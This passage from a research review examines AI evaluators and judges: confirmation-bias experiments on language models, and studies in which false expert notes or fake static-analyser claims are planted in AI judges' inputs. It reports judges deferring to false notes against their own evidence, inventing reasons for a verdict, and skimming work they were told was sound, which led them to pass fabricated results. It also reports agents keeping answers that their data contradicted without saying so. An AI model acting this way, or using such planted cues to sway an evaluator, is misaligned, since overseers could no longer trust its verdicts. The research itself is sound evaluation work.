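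The hypotheses in *HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan, 2026) are scoring criteria, such as that a coherent summary has a clear introduction, body and conclusion. The system derives them from 30 human ratings and summaries of published research, and keeps the five whose scores best match the ratings. A model then scores each text from 1 to 5 on each criterion separately, and the system averages the scores. Because the criteria are set before the model sees the text, they can't be guesses about that text's flaws.

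Letting the model invent the criteria without human ratings or published research lowered agreement with people by 7.25 per cent on average. Combining all five criteria into one instruction lowered it by 8.19 per cent. Scoring each criterion separately also limits the damage from a single misjudgement. If the model wrongly gives a text 1 instead of 5 on one criterion, the average drops by 0.8 points, whereas one false suspicion can decide the verdict in the branch-and-rethink model.

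The same averaging would be poor at catching a serious flaw, because an otherwise excellent answer with an invented citation would lose less than a point. HypoEval's tests used summaries and stories, where quality is largely a matter of degree, so its success there may not extend to proofs or programs.

Writing criteria first doesn't always help. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) examines evaluators in which one model writes criteria for a question and another uses them to choose the best answer. In one such system, Rubric-ARM-8B, the judge did better without the criteria, even though the developers had trained the system for this arrangement. One problem is that the first model writes the criteria without seeing the answers, so they may not fit how the answers actually differ. The branch-and-rethink model avoids this problem by reading the answers before it guesses, but doing so can also give it a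 mistaken first impression.

### Newer evaluators

Several designs from 2026 address the gaps more directly. One of them, the evaluator in *LLM-as-an-Improver*, checks an AI agent's work one requirement at a time. Its prompt specifies in advance what evidence would support the requirement and what would show a violation. The model must answer "satisfied", "violated" or "unknown" and cite entries from the agent's records. The system changes any verdict without valid evidence to "unknown". Such an evaluator couldn't report a violation just because an answer seemed careless, but it could still misread a real passage it cited.

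Training can also penalise both errors. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), an evaluator labels each step of an agent's work as correct or incorrect. When the agent has failed its task, the reward is

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V,

where R_c is the evaluator's accuracy on the correct steps, R_i is its accuracy on the incorrect ones, and V is 1 if its overall verdict is right. Take a failed task with eight sound steps and two faulty ones. An evaluator that catches both faults but also flags four sound steps gets 0.5 for the product, and so does one that flags a single real fault and nothing else. With the right overall verdict, each earns 0.65. Flagging all ten steps reduces the product to zero.

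If the agent succeeded, the evaluator gets the step reward only by labelling every step as correct. This strongly discourages false alarms, but it would also penalise an evaluator for flagging a real mistake that did no harm. The method needs labels showing which steps are faulty, which are much harder to get than a preference between two answers.

*AgentV-RL* (2026) uses an evaluator that works in stages. Its final-stage prompt includes an instruction to reject a solution if any earlier step contained an error or if the evaluator notices a new inconsistency. An evaluator that had concentrated on the wrong calculation would therefore get another chance to notice the false citation. But the prompt has no instruction to withdraw an earlier accusation that turns out to be mistaken, so it seems better suited to reducing missed flaws than false alarms.

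An evaluator may ignore a chance to check for itself if earlier text has already defined the problem. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges read a debate about a proposed answer and could test programs themselves. When a judge endorsed a wrong answer in a programming case, it had run only the tests already mentioned in the debate 35 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on which models took part. At least one judge also did this when its verdict was right, so the habit may not have caused all of those errors. The critics in the debates endorsed wrong answers more often than they made up objections to correct ones. These models were responding to somebody else's proposal, and a model that starts from its own suspicion might instead tend to find flaws in correct answers.

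## Experiments on language models testing their own guesses

In several experiments from 2026, language models guessed a hidden rule, chose how to test the guess, and decided whether to keep it. An evaluator that guesses the flaw first also has to test its own guess, though it is looking for a flaw in finished work rather than a rule. These rule-finding games mostly measure how models search for evidence, while other recent experiments measure how they respond to it.

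### A number game

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted Wason's number task for language models. The model sees three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, learns whether they fit, and guesses again, for 45 rounds. Nobody tells it whether its guesses are right.

Suppose the rule is that all three numbers are even, and the model's first example is 12, −36, −36. It might guess that the second and third numbers must be equal. Testing 2, 4, 4 would not reveal the mistake, because those numbers fit both the rule and the guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would refute the guess, because those numbers fit the rule even though the last two differ.

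A test is compatible if the proposed numbers fit the model's current guess, and incompatible if they don't. The measure of confirmation bias is

I:C = incompatible tests / compatible tests,

added up over 80 games, leaving out any tests after the first correct guess. A lower ratio means more one-sided testing.

The study lists eight distinct models as eleven because it counts three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models twice, with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before responding. The last two columns of the table show success with two interventions that Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed from experiments on people.

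| Model | I:C | Success (%) | With two rules (%) | With opposites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without thinking* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 23 | 13 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 33 | 10 | 36 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.37 | 21 | 20 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 11 | 14 | 16 |
| *With thinking* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 21 | 40 | 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.19 | 34 | 58 | 48 |
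| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | 41 | 60 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 0.32 | 35 | 50 | 46 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.36 | 50 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 73 | 78 | 78 |

Every model made more compatible tests than incompatible ones. Before any intervention, success rates ranged from 6 to 73 per cent, and across models and prompts a higher ratio was associated with more success.

One-sided testing can't fully explain failure, though. Switching on thinking helped all three Qwen3 models find the rule more often, perhaps because they thought of better guesses, even though their lower ratios show that they tested more one-sidedly. Qwen3-14B's ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19.

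The success rates are also an imperfect measure of how well the models test their guesses. A game counts as a success if the model ever states the right rule, even if it later abandons that rule, so a model that changes its guess often has more chances to succeed. All of GPT-4o's successes came on its first guess, before it had tested anything.

The ratio counts every compatible test as a sign of bias, but Klayman and Ha showed that a positive test can refute a guess that is too broad. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their rules are generally broad, so guesses are likely to be too narrow. A few of the rules are not broad, however, such as the rule that all three numbers are cubes.

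In a further check, the Qwen3 models, with thinking on, were given a list of possible rules and told that each was equally likely. With only four tests, they found the rule in 69 to 79 per cent of games, and their ratios rose to between 0.55 and 1.00. The games were shorter and easier, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that models test more evenly when they can see the alternatives.

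### Stating two rules and constructing opposites

The two-rule intervention, Dual-Goal, divides all sets of numbers into two kinds: those that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and those that don't, called MED. The model has to state a rule for each kind, and after each test it receives "DAX" or "MED" as feedback instead of "yes" or "no". A set that breaks the hidden rule then becomes an example of a kind the model is trying to describe, rather than a failure.

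The other intervention, Think-in-Opposites, tells the model to pick a feature of an example and try numbers with the opposite feature. If the example is in descending order, the model might try an ascending set. The prompt also tells the model to try sets that contradict its current idea.

Jhaveri and colleagues say that the interventions raised average success from 42 to 56 per cent, which matches the results for the six models with thinking, averaged over both interventions. The five models without thinking started at about 19 per cent. Constructing opposites raised their average to 25 per cent, but stating two rules lowered it to 13. Qwen3-32B without thinking fell from 33 to 10 per cent. Neither intervention significantly changed the ratio in these five models, so the small gain from constructing opposites may not have come from less one-sided testing.

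The benefit of stating two rules also varied with the kind of rule. Averaged over the six thinking models, success on rules about positive and negative numbers rose from 14 to 72 per cent. On rules about properties such as being prime, it fell from 65 to 57 per cent. Constructing opposites helped with all four kinds of rule.

When the models had the list of possible rules, constructing opposites roughly doubled the ratios of the two larger models but hardly changed their success rates. Qwen3-14B stayed at 79 per cent, and Qwen3-32B rose from 77 to 79. The games may have been too easy to show a benefit, or wider testing may help mainly by prompting new ideas, which matters less when the models already have the list.

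### Training models to test differently

Prompts have to be written for each task, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried training instead. They collected 72,000 tests that a model had proposed while following the opposites prompt, then trained a model to propose the same tests without that prompt.

Qwen3-32B, trained on its own tests, went from 41 to 64 per cent success, and its ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.33. Qwen3-8B, trained the same way, went from 21 to 35 per cent, an improvement just short of statistical significance. When the 8B model learned from the 32B model's tests instead, it reached 59 per cent. But it reached 44 per cent when it learned from tests the 32B model had proposed under the ordinary prompt, even though its ratio did not change significantly. Some of the improvement therefore came from copying a more capable model rather than from testing less one-sidedly.

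The training partly carried over to a different game, in which a model works out which objects switch on a machine. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57 to 77 per cent, while the 8B model barely improved.

The benefit of the training also carried over to mathematics. The models attempted competition problems and, when told an answer was wrong, tried again, up to five times. On AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school competition, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60 per cent after the training, up from 33 per cent before. On a harder set called Beyond AIME, it solved 40 per cent, up from 30. The 32B model's gains were small and not statistically significant.

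This is the most encouraging result for evaluators, because the training included no practice in correcting mathematics. However, the models had definite information that their last answer was wrong, while an evaluator rereading an answer has to detect the error in its guess without that information. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with a model trained on ordinary tests, so the improvement may not have come from learning to look for contrary evidence.

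### Games in which positive tests cannot refute the guess

Jhaveri and colleagues didn't control whether a model's guess was too narrow or too broad. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed FalsifyBench so that the guess would usually be too narrow. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", but the three examples come from a smaller category inside it, such as "vertebrate". A model that sees a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier will probably guess something like "vertebrates". Every vertebrate is an animal, so every positive test will succeed. Only testing something outside the guess, such as a beetle, can reveal that the rule is broader.

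Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns. Unlike in the number game, each model chose when to announce its answer and learned whether it was right. A second copy of the same model judged the tests and answers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule most often, in 75 per cent of games, followed by its GPT-OSS-120B with 68 per cent. The best model without a reasoning stage, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41 per cent. Reasoning didn't guarantee success, since the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano found it in only 12 per cent.

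Only 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for the models without a reasoning stage. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.78. Bertolazzi and colleagues found the same relationship when they analysed all 1,200 games individually and allowed for differences between models. They estimated that a model with an even chance of winning when 30 per cent of its tests were positive would have about a 16 per cent chance when 70 per cent were. Mistakes by the judging model made little difference.

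GPT-5-Mini also compared each guess with the true rule, turn by turn. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the tests. The more positive tests a model made, the less often its tests refuted its guess, with a correlation of −0.94. The design nearly guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the games worked as intended, not that negative tests are better in general.

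Models also failed because they made the wrong kind of guess. In 92 per cent of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it at some point guessed a rule about the words themselves, such as that they all began with the same letter. These guesses may have been a symptom of failure, since a model that has run out of sensible ideas will try strange ones. An evaluator could have a similar problem if it suspected the formatting of an answer whose real flaw was a false citation. Testing that suspicion more even-handedly would show that the formatting was fine, but the evaluator would still need to think of checking the citation.

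*Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) tested twelve models on Eleusis, a card game with a hidden rule, and found that they ranged from overcautious to reckless.

### How an early belief shapes a chain of reasoning

In the rule games, the answer to each test comes from outside the model. But an evaluator mostly has to produce its own evidence by reasoning about the text, and an early belief can influence that reasoning.

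Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They first measured how probable each model considered each answer when it had to respond immediately, and used this as a stand-in for its prior belief. The model then wrote out its reasoning and answered. If Q is the question, R the reasoning and A the answer, the process has two stages:

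P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R).

A prior belief can affect the reasoning a model writes or how the model uses that reasoning. Wan and colleagues found signs of both. When Mistral-7B had a strong belief about a common-sense question, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer reasons against the other options, and more often ended with its original answer. The quality of the reasoning also had less influence on its final choice.

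The researchers then gave one model another model's reasoning for an answer that differed from its own. OLMo2-7B accepted Mistral-7B's conclusion on 78 per cent of common-sense questions when its own belief was weak, and on 50 per cent when its belief was strong. For Mistral-7B with OLMo2-7B's reasoning, the rate fell similarly, from 83 to 51 per cent.

Holding on to a strong belief isn't necessarily a bias, because a model may be confident for good reason. The study is also correlational, and easy questions may need less reasoning. Stronger evidence of bias is that reasoning helped least where beliefs could interfere most. It lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions from 71 to 69 per cent, but raised its accuracy on algebra problems from 22 to 34 per cent.

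None of these models had written its belief down, so the study can't show whether writing down a guess adds to the effect. To help find out, researchers could use Wan and colleagues' method to measure the probability an evaluator assigns to a flaw before it writes anything, after it writes a guess, and after it rereads.

More reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005". The year was wrong, and the paper describes models inventing details to support such beliefs. According to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models' beliefs before and after step-by-step reasoning are highly correlated, and models keep their prior belief more often when they read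 the supporting evidence first. This order effect may matter for a guess-first evaluator, which always reads its accusation before it starts rereading.

### Newer models and other tasks

Most of the models tested in the number game are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the strongest models of late 2026. The closest follow-up, *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), gave nine models general rules about invented things, then added one fact at a time. Some facts supported a conclusion and others created an exception, as when learning that a bird is a penguin overturns the conclusion that it can fly. After each fact, the model said whether the conclusion still held.

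Sadhu and colleagues took cases where a model had just answered yes and compared its accuracy after a fact that supported the conclusion with its accuracy after one that defeated it. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the gap was 94 percentage points on one type of problem and 25 on another. On the first type, it correctly changed its answer only 3.5 per cent of the time. Google's Gemma-4-31B had a gap of 9 points on the same problems.

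A large gap could have causes other than confirmation bias. A model that always repeated its last answer would answer correctly after every supporting fact and incorrectly after every defeating one. A model that tended to say yes would show a similar gap. Understanding an exception may also be harder than accepting support.

Some models recognised contrary evidence but often didn't act on it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 per cent of the contrary facts as weakening the conclusion, but changed its answer in only 20 per cent of those cases. An evaluator that did this might confirm that 40,000 × 1.25 is 50,000 and still report an arithmetic error.

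Thinking reduced Qwen3-32B's gap from 67 points to 1, although it had made the same model's tests more one-sided in the number game. The two results are compatible because Sadhu and colleagues supplied the evidence, while in the number game the model had to choose what to look for. Thinking may help a model interpret evidence without making it search more widely. If so, it would do more to prevent false alarms than missed flaws. But GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points.

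*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models simply share the human bias. Seven models made management decisions in short scenarios, with and without details that tend to bias people. In the scenarios about confirmation bias, all seven moved in the opposite direction from people on average. But there were only five such scenarios, and the result wasn't statistically significant. Across all six biases in the study, more thinking didn't reliably reduce the effects.

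Both studies tested GPT-5.1. In one, it almost never abandoned a conclusion, while in the other it tended in the opposite direction from the human bias. It therefore makes little sense to treat confirmation bias as a fixed trait that developers can measure in one task and assume in another, so they have to test evaluators on evaluation tasks.

Studies of AI agents doing scientific work come a little closer to showing how language models test their own guesses. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed agents built on three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to labels assigned by a language model, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68 per cent of the records and revised a belief in response to evidence that refuted it in 26 per cent. The other 74 per cent are not all errors, because an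 agent that starts with the right hypothesis has nothing to revise.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tests this more directly by changing the data. When the experimenters removed the evidence for the correct answer, agents built on Claude models still earned 77 per cent of the benchmark's credit. The agents often noticed that the evidence was gone but gave the original answer anyway. When the experimenters reversed the evidence, most of the agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. An agent could reasonably trust established biology over one odd dataset, but it should say that the data contradict its answer.

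### Hidden rules and hidden flaws

The rule games give some reason to expect that an evaluator left to itself will mostly check the flaw it guessed. In the town population example, it would recheck the multiplication, neglect the cited article, and so miss a flaw.

The number-rule experiments give much less reason to expect false alarms. A model that proposes 2, 4, 5 is told for certain whether those numbers fit the rule, whereas an evaluator has to decide for itself whether a suspicious step is wrong, and may misjudge it. The experiments also always have a rule to find, but an answer may have no flaws. The experiments by Wan and colleagues and by Sadhu and colleagues are more relevant to false alarms, because their models had to interpret evidence. Those models were answering questions, though, rather than judging someone else's work.

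Most of the models in these games also had no special training for the task, whereas the branch-and-rethink model was trained for its own task. Jhaveri and colleagues showed that training can change how a model tests its guesses, so an evaluator might have learned to test them better, or worse if its rewards never depended on looking further.

Researchers could calculate a version of the I:C ratio for evaluators by dividing the number of checks outside the failure guess by the number inside it. Jiao and colleagues' figures allow a very rough estimate. On coding tasks, their model devoted over 75 per cent of its text to two criteria. If it had chosen those two, the ratio would be below 0.33, which is within the range of the models in the number game. But a low ratio may be sensible when errors are rare and the guesses are good, so researchers would also need to count the flaws the evaluator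 missed.

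## Experiments that plant a suspicion or an assurance in an AI judge

Unlike the rule games, some experiments test models that are judging someone's work. Researchers plant a cue in the judge's input, either a suspicion that the work is faulty or an assurance that it is sound, and check whether the verdict changes. Because they know whether the work is faulty, they can count the errors the cue causes.

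The two most detailed studies, both from late 2026, seem to contradict each other. In one, false reports of failure led judges to reject good work. In the other, such reports did no measurable harm, but false assurances did.

### An expert's verdict against the evidence

Brown and colleagues gave records of work by AI agents to four judges: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge assessed about 980 tasks from five datasets, which covered databases, file systems, web research, command-line work and software repairs. Automatic checks established whether the agent had succeeded.

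Each judge first assessed every task three times without a cue, and the majority decided its initial verdict. It then assessed the task three more times with a note in its instructions that contradicted that verdict. If the judge had passed the work, the note reported that a domain expert had confidently found some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed it, the note reported that the expert had found all of them met. The note was therefore correct exactly when the judge's initial verdict was wrong.

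| Judge | Accuracy without a note (%) | Correct verdicts overturned (%) | Wrong verdicts corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76 | 38 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 11 | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 24 | 46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71 | 28 | 42 |

The study's headline figure is that a false note overturns up to 40 per cent of correct verdicts, which is roughly Opus 4.7's overall rate. Rates on individual datasets ranged from 3 per cent, for Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs, to 77 per cent, for Qwen3-235B on databases (36 of 47 verdicts). Opus 4.7 was the easiest judge to sway, although it was the most accurate when given no note. Sonnet 4.6 may have resisted the notes partly because it was biased towards its own work, since it had also produced the software repairs and command-line work it was judging.

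All four judges gave up wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones. A judge that only copied the expert would have given up both equally, so the evidence still had some influence. However, the wrong verdicts were probably less stable to begin with.

Chance could account for some of the reversals, because any random change to a correct verdict counts as harm. A note from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned 8 per cent of correct verdicts, compared with 26 per cent for the expert's note. Chance therefore explains at most about a third of the expert's effect.

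False reports of failure usually overturned a larger share of correct verdicts than false reports of success did. The shares were 61 per cent against 34 on databases, 50 against 18 on file systems, 53 against 14 on web research, and 28 against 5 on command-line work. The exception was software repairs, where false reports of failure overturned 21 per cent and false reports of success 36 per cent.

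### What the judges did with the evidence

Three language models compared each harmful reversal with the same judge's run without the note and assigned it one of three mechanisms. The most common mechanism for both Claude judges was over-trust, in which the judge finds the right evidence but reverses its verdict anyway. In one case, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence" and marked the work as failed.

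Brown and colleagues call it hallucination when the judge invents a reason. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly by size, but then decided that the agent had worked in a backup copy of the folder. The judge's own check had shown that the agent had worked in the folder under evaluation.

The third mechanism is under-investigation, where the judge checks too little and can miss a flaw. An agent was supposed to analyse a database of 300,024 employees, but made up tables with 12 rows and analysed those. When the judge had no note about the work, it counted the real records and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. With a note that the work was complete, it made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never opened the real tables, and scored the work 95.

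Three people also labelled 97 of the reversals without seeing the models' labels. By majority vote, they attributed 73 per cent to over-trust, 18 per cent to under-investigation and 9 per cent to hallucination. The models found hallucination nearly three times as often as the people did, so the models' figures for hallucination are probably too high.

Over-trust includes cases where the judge checks the facts itself but the note biases how it weighs them. In one task, an agent had to identify East Asian stringed instruments in the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and it called an erhu a huqin, the family of instruments that includes the erhu. The judge considered this close enough without the note, but with the note it looked up the same facts and called the answer incorrect. A judge's own suspicion could also bias how it weighs evidence. Brown and colleagues don't say what share of the harmful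 over-trust cases were like this.

The two Claude judges reversed correct verdicts more often in longer investigations, while the other two judges did so less often. Difficult tasks may cause both long investigations and reversals, and a judge whose findings conflict with an expert's has a good reason to keep looking. The pattern therefore does not establish that checking more made the Claude judges worse.

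### Asserting a flaw or asking for a check

To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 work that had failed and a list of seven or nine kinds of error, and asked which were present. They compared its answers with and without a note that named them all, and measured the share of unmarked kinds that it added with the note. If it marked two of seven kinds without a note and four with one, it had added two of the remaining five, an effect of 40 per cent.

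A note saying that an expert's screening had found the errors had an effect of 65 per cent. The effect fell to 22 per cent when the note said the errors had been flagged and needed verification. An evaluator can word a failure guess in either way, as "step 3 is wrong" or "check whether step 3 is wrong". If the result carries over to these guesses, the second wording should cause much less over-confirmation.

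The effect also depended on how certain the note sounded. It was 62 per cent when the note said "definitely" and 22 per cent when it said "possibly". A note attributed to a domain expert had an effect of 80 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for a note with no source and 38 per cent for one attributed to an earlier LLM judge. The strongest note lost almost half its effect when it appeared in the record of the agent's work rather than in the judge's instructions.

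These percentages aren't false-alarm rates, because some of the errors that Sonnet 4.6 added may have been real. The work had failed, and nobody had established which kinds of error it contained. This caveat applies especially to the notes that included a request for a check, which might have worked as intended.

### Helpful reversals and four mitigations

A true note sometimes led the judge to investigate better. In one case, an agent had claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the page with the list was blocked. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was right. With a note that the work had failed, the judge found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't there. About a third of the helpful reversals came from new checks like this one. In the others, the judge either reinterpreted evidence it already had or just copied the expert.

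Brown and colleagues tested four ways of protecting Sonnet 4.6 from false notes:

| Mitigation | Correct verdicts overturned (%) | Wrong verdicts corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5 | 12 |
| Checklist that requires evidence for each requirement | 16 | 19 |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8 | 13 |
| Second pass that overturns unsupported failures | 16 | 29 |

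The most protective measures also prevented the most corrections. Protection is still worthwhile if the judge is usually right. Suppose a judge gets 75 of 100 tasks right and a note contradicts it every time. Without protection, it loses 13.5 correct verdicts and gains 7.5, a net loss of 6. With the instruction not to defer, it loses 3.75 and gains 3, a net loss of 0.75.

That instruction is of little use to an evaluator that guesses the flaw first, because ignoring the guess would defeat the purpose of making it. The checklist and the second pass are easier to adapt, but they hardly reduced the harm. Requiring evidence doesn't stop a judge from misinterpreting real evidence, as the judge did with the erhu.

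### Notes about particular lines of code

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) planted much more specific claims. They asked language models to audit pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a function with a known security flaw and its repaired version. The model also received notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's code.

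For flawed functions, Liu and Gao invented assurances. One note claimed that line 12 checks that a number is not negative, when line 12 contains only a return statement. For repaired functions, they wrote false alarms, such as a claim that the check added by the repair is missing. They compared the verdicts with those the same model gave when it saw true notes about the same operations:

| Model | Flawed functions detected, true notes → false assurances | Repaired functions cleared, true notes → false alarms |
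|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.79 |
| deepseek-flash (reasoning) | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.37 → 0.55 |
| deepseek-v4-pro (reasoning) | 0.97 → 0.83 | 0.29 → 0.32 |
| qwen-plus | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.31 → 0.39 |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten flawed functions that it had detected with true notes, and detected one that it had missed. With false alarms, it cleared eight more repaired functions and flagged none that it had otherwise cleared. The alarm seems to have directed the model to the right line, where it found the supposedly missing check.

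A model that already flags nearly everything has little room to respond to an alarm. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)].

The first bracket uses flawed functions and the second uses repaired ones. If a model followed both kinds of false note equally, A would be zero. In a test on seven new models, with the hypothesis and analysis fixed beforehand, A averaged 0.16, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of these seven models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations in the study.

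The models apparently checked alarms more than assurances. By a conservative automatic count, deepseek-chat disputed 80 per cent of false alarms but only 28 per cent of false assurances. It could recognise most false assurances but often didn't check them. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79 per cent of the false alarms and 76 per cent of the false assurances.

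### Suspicions about the wrong place

One condition comes close to testing whether a suspicion about one place makes an auditor miss a flaw elsewhere. In it, the auditor received true notes that raised concerns only about operations away from the code that the repair changed. Compared with no notes, these notes changed accuracy by 0.00 for deepseek-chat and 0.01 for deepseek-flash.

This is encouraging because an evaluator with the wrong guess might still notice a flaw it didn't anticipate. But the figures combine flawed and repaired functions, so a drop in detections could have been offset by a drop in false alarms. The functions were also at most 150 lines long, short enough for an auditor to read in full regardless of what the notes point to. A misdirected suspicion could do more harm in a long agent record.

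A small pilot with deepseek-chat was less encouraging. Without notes, the model judged 10 of 30 pairs correctly, flagging the flawed version and clearing the repaired one. With the analyser's facts, it judged 11 correctly. When the same facts were presented as a checklist, the number fell to 5 or 6, because the model declared more functions safe once it had dealt with every item. An evaluator that has finished checking its guesses could likewise conclude that nothing else needs attention.

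In another version of the pilot, the model gave a verdict and then reconsidered it in light of the concerns. It judged 9 pairs correctly. It changed seven verdicts, and in five of those it wrongly flagged a function it had correctly cleared. Reconsidering this way resembles rereading after guessing a flaw, and the false alarms suggest over-confirmation, but five functions are too few to establish a pattern.

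### Checking claims in a separate step

Liu and Gao tried eight ways to make models less likely to accept false assurances. Rewording each assurance as something to verify worked best at first, raising deepseek-chat's detection from 0.64 to 0.82. On 192 new pairs, detection rose only from 0.38 to 0.45, which was not statistically significant. The first result probably exaggerated the benefit, because Liu and Gao picked the best of four methods using the same functions on which they measured its success. This is also a reason for caution about the wording effect that Brown and colleagues found in a single model.

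Printing the cited line of code beside each note had no effect, even when the line plainly contradicted the note. It worked better to use a separate call to the model to check every claim against the code. The auditor then saw the notes that passed this check and a list of the claims that the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, this method raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 0.54 to 0.66 without reducing accuracy when the notes were true.

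With qwen-plus, detection rose from 0.78 to 0.84, but the difference was not significant. Its detection with true notes fell by 5 points, which could also be chance. The remedy therefore has clear support in only one model.

During development, showing the refuted claims worked better than silently removing them. This suggests using a separate call to test a guess-first evaluator's guess and telling the evaluator if the guess was wrong, though that would help only with false alarms.

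### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely explanation is that some claims were easier for a judge to check than others. A judge can refute "this line lacks a check" by looking at the nearby code, but to refute "some requirements are unmet" it has to examine every requirement, and in most work something is debatable.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, used functions from the same collection as Liu and Gao but planted a bare verdict, telling eight models that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe or vulnerable. Six of the eight raised more false alarms after "vulnerable" than after "safe", including DeepSeek V3.1 (by 20 percentage points) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (by 32). Models that audit code are therefore not always immune to false suspicions. The comparison with Liu and Gao is imperfect, because these models could write explanations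 of at most ten words, while Liu and Gao's models reasoned step by step.

Naming a kind of error is apparently not specific enough. Sonnet 4.6 accepted most of the errors in Brown and colleagues' notes, but names such as "schema linking error" gave it no particular place to look. Software repairs, the dataset on which false assurances did more harm than false reports of failure, also came with tests the judge could run. That fits the explanation, although false reports of failure still overturned 21 per cent of correct verdicts there.

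The source's authority explains less of the effect. Attributing the errors to an automated checker instead of a domain expert reduced the effect from 80 to 54 per cent, which is still large. In Liu and Gao's study, false alarms and false assurances came from the same analyser, so its authority can't explain why only the assurances misled the models.

How often a judge flags functions to begin with explains some individual results. Moonshot AI's kimi-k2.6 flagged 79 per cent of functions even with true notes, and neither kind of false note changed that rate. But deepseek-chat flagged only 36 per cent of functions when given no notes, so it had room to raise more false alarms and didn't.

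The studies also used different baselines. Brown and colleagues compared a false note with no note, whereas Liu and Gao compared false notes with true notes about the same code. The rise from 0.67 to 0.79 therefore means that false alarms did better than true notes, not necessarily that they did better than no note.

If checkability is the main reason, the effect of a failure guess should depend on how precisely the evaluator words it. A suspicion about a particular calculation should do less harm than a suspicion of carelessness or a broad heading like those in the branch-and-rethink model's prompt.

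### More suspicion without better detection

Shahriar and colleagues also varied the task, asking models either to verify that code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify potential violations. Asking for violations raised detection by about 20 percentage points on average, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by about 18. These changes almost cancel out in the earlier formula for the reward gap, J = 1 − a − m, so the more suspicious auditor would be hardly any better at training another model.

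Across all the manipulations, including a prior verdict and a description of the code's author, the rates of detection and false alarms rose and fell almost exactly together. However, the models could barely tell flawed functions from repaired ones under any condition, since only about half of the functions they flagged were flawed. A judge that can't tell two things apart will tend to treat them alike whatever the cue. A suspicion might help more on a task the judge can do well.

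Some of the extra detections reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was more likely to call code vulnerable when told that a principal security engineer had written it, and it changed nine verdicts on flawed functions from safe to vulnerable. It identified the real flaw in two of those functions, was partly right about two, and was wrong about five. In one of the five, it reported a nonexistent pointer error when the real problem was a failure to check for duplicate names.

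A planted verdict can also push a model towards disagreement. GPT-5.2's flaw detection rate was 9 percentage points lower when it was told that the code was vulnerable than when it was given a neutral prompt.

### Earlier scores and labels

A low earlier score can also plant a suspicion. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight judges to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, they told the judge that the text was a revision and that the previous attempt had received a score below 4, which they chose at random. Each text was the same whatever earlier score the judge was given.

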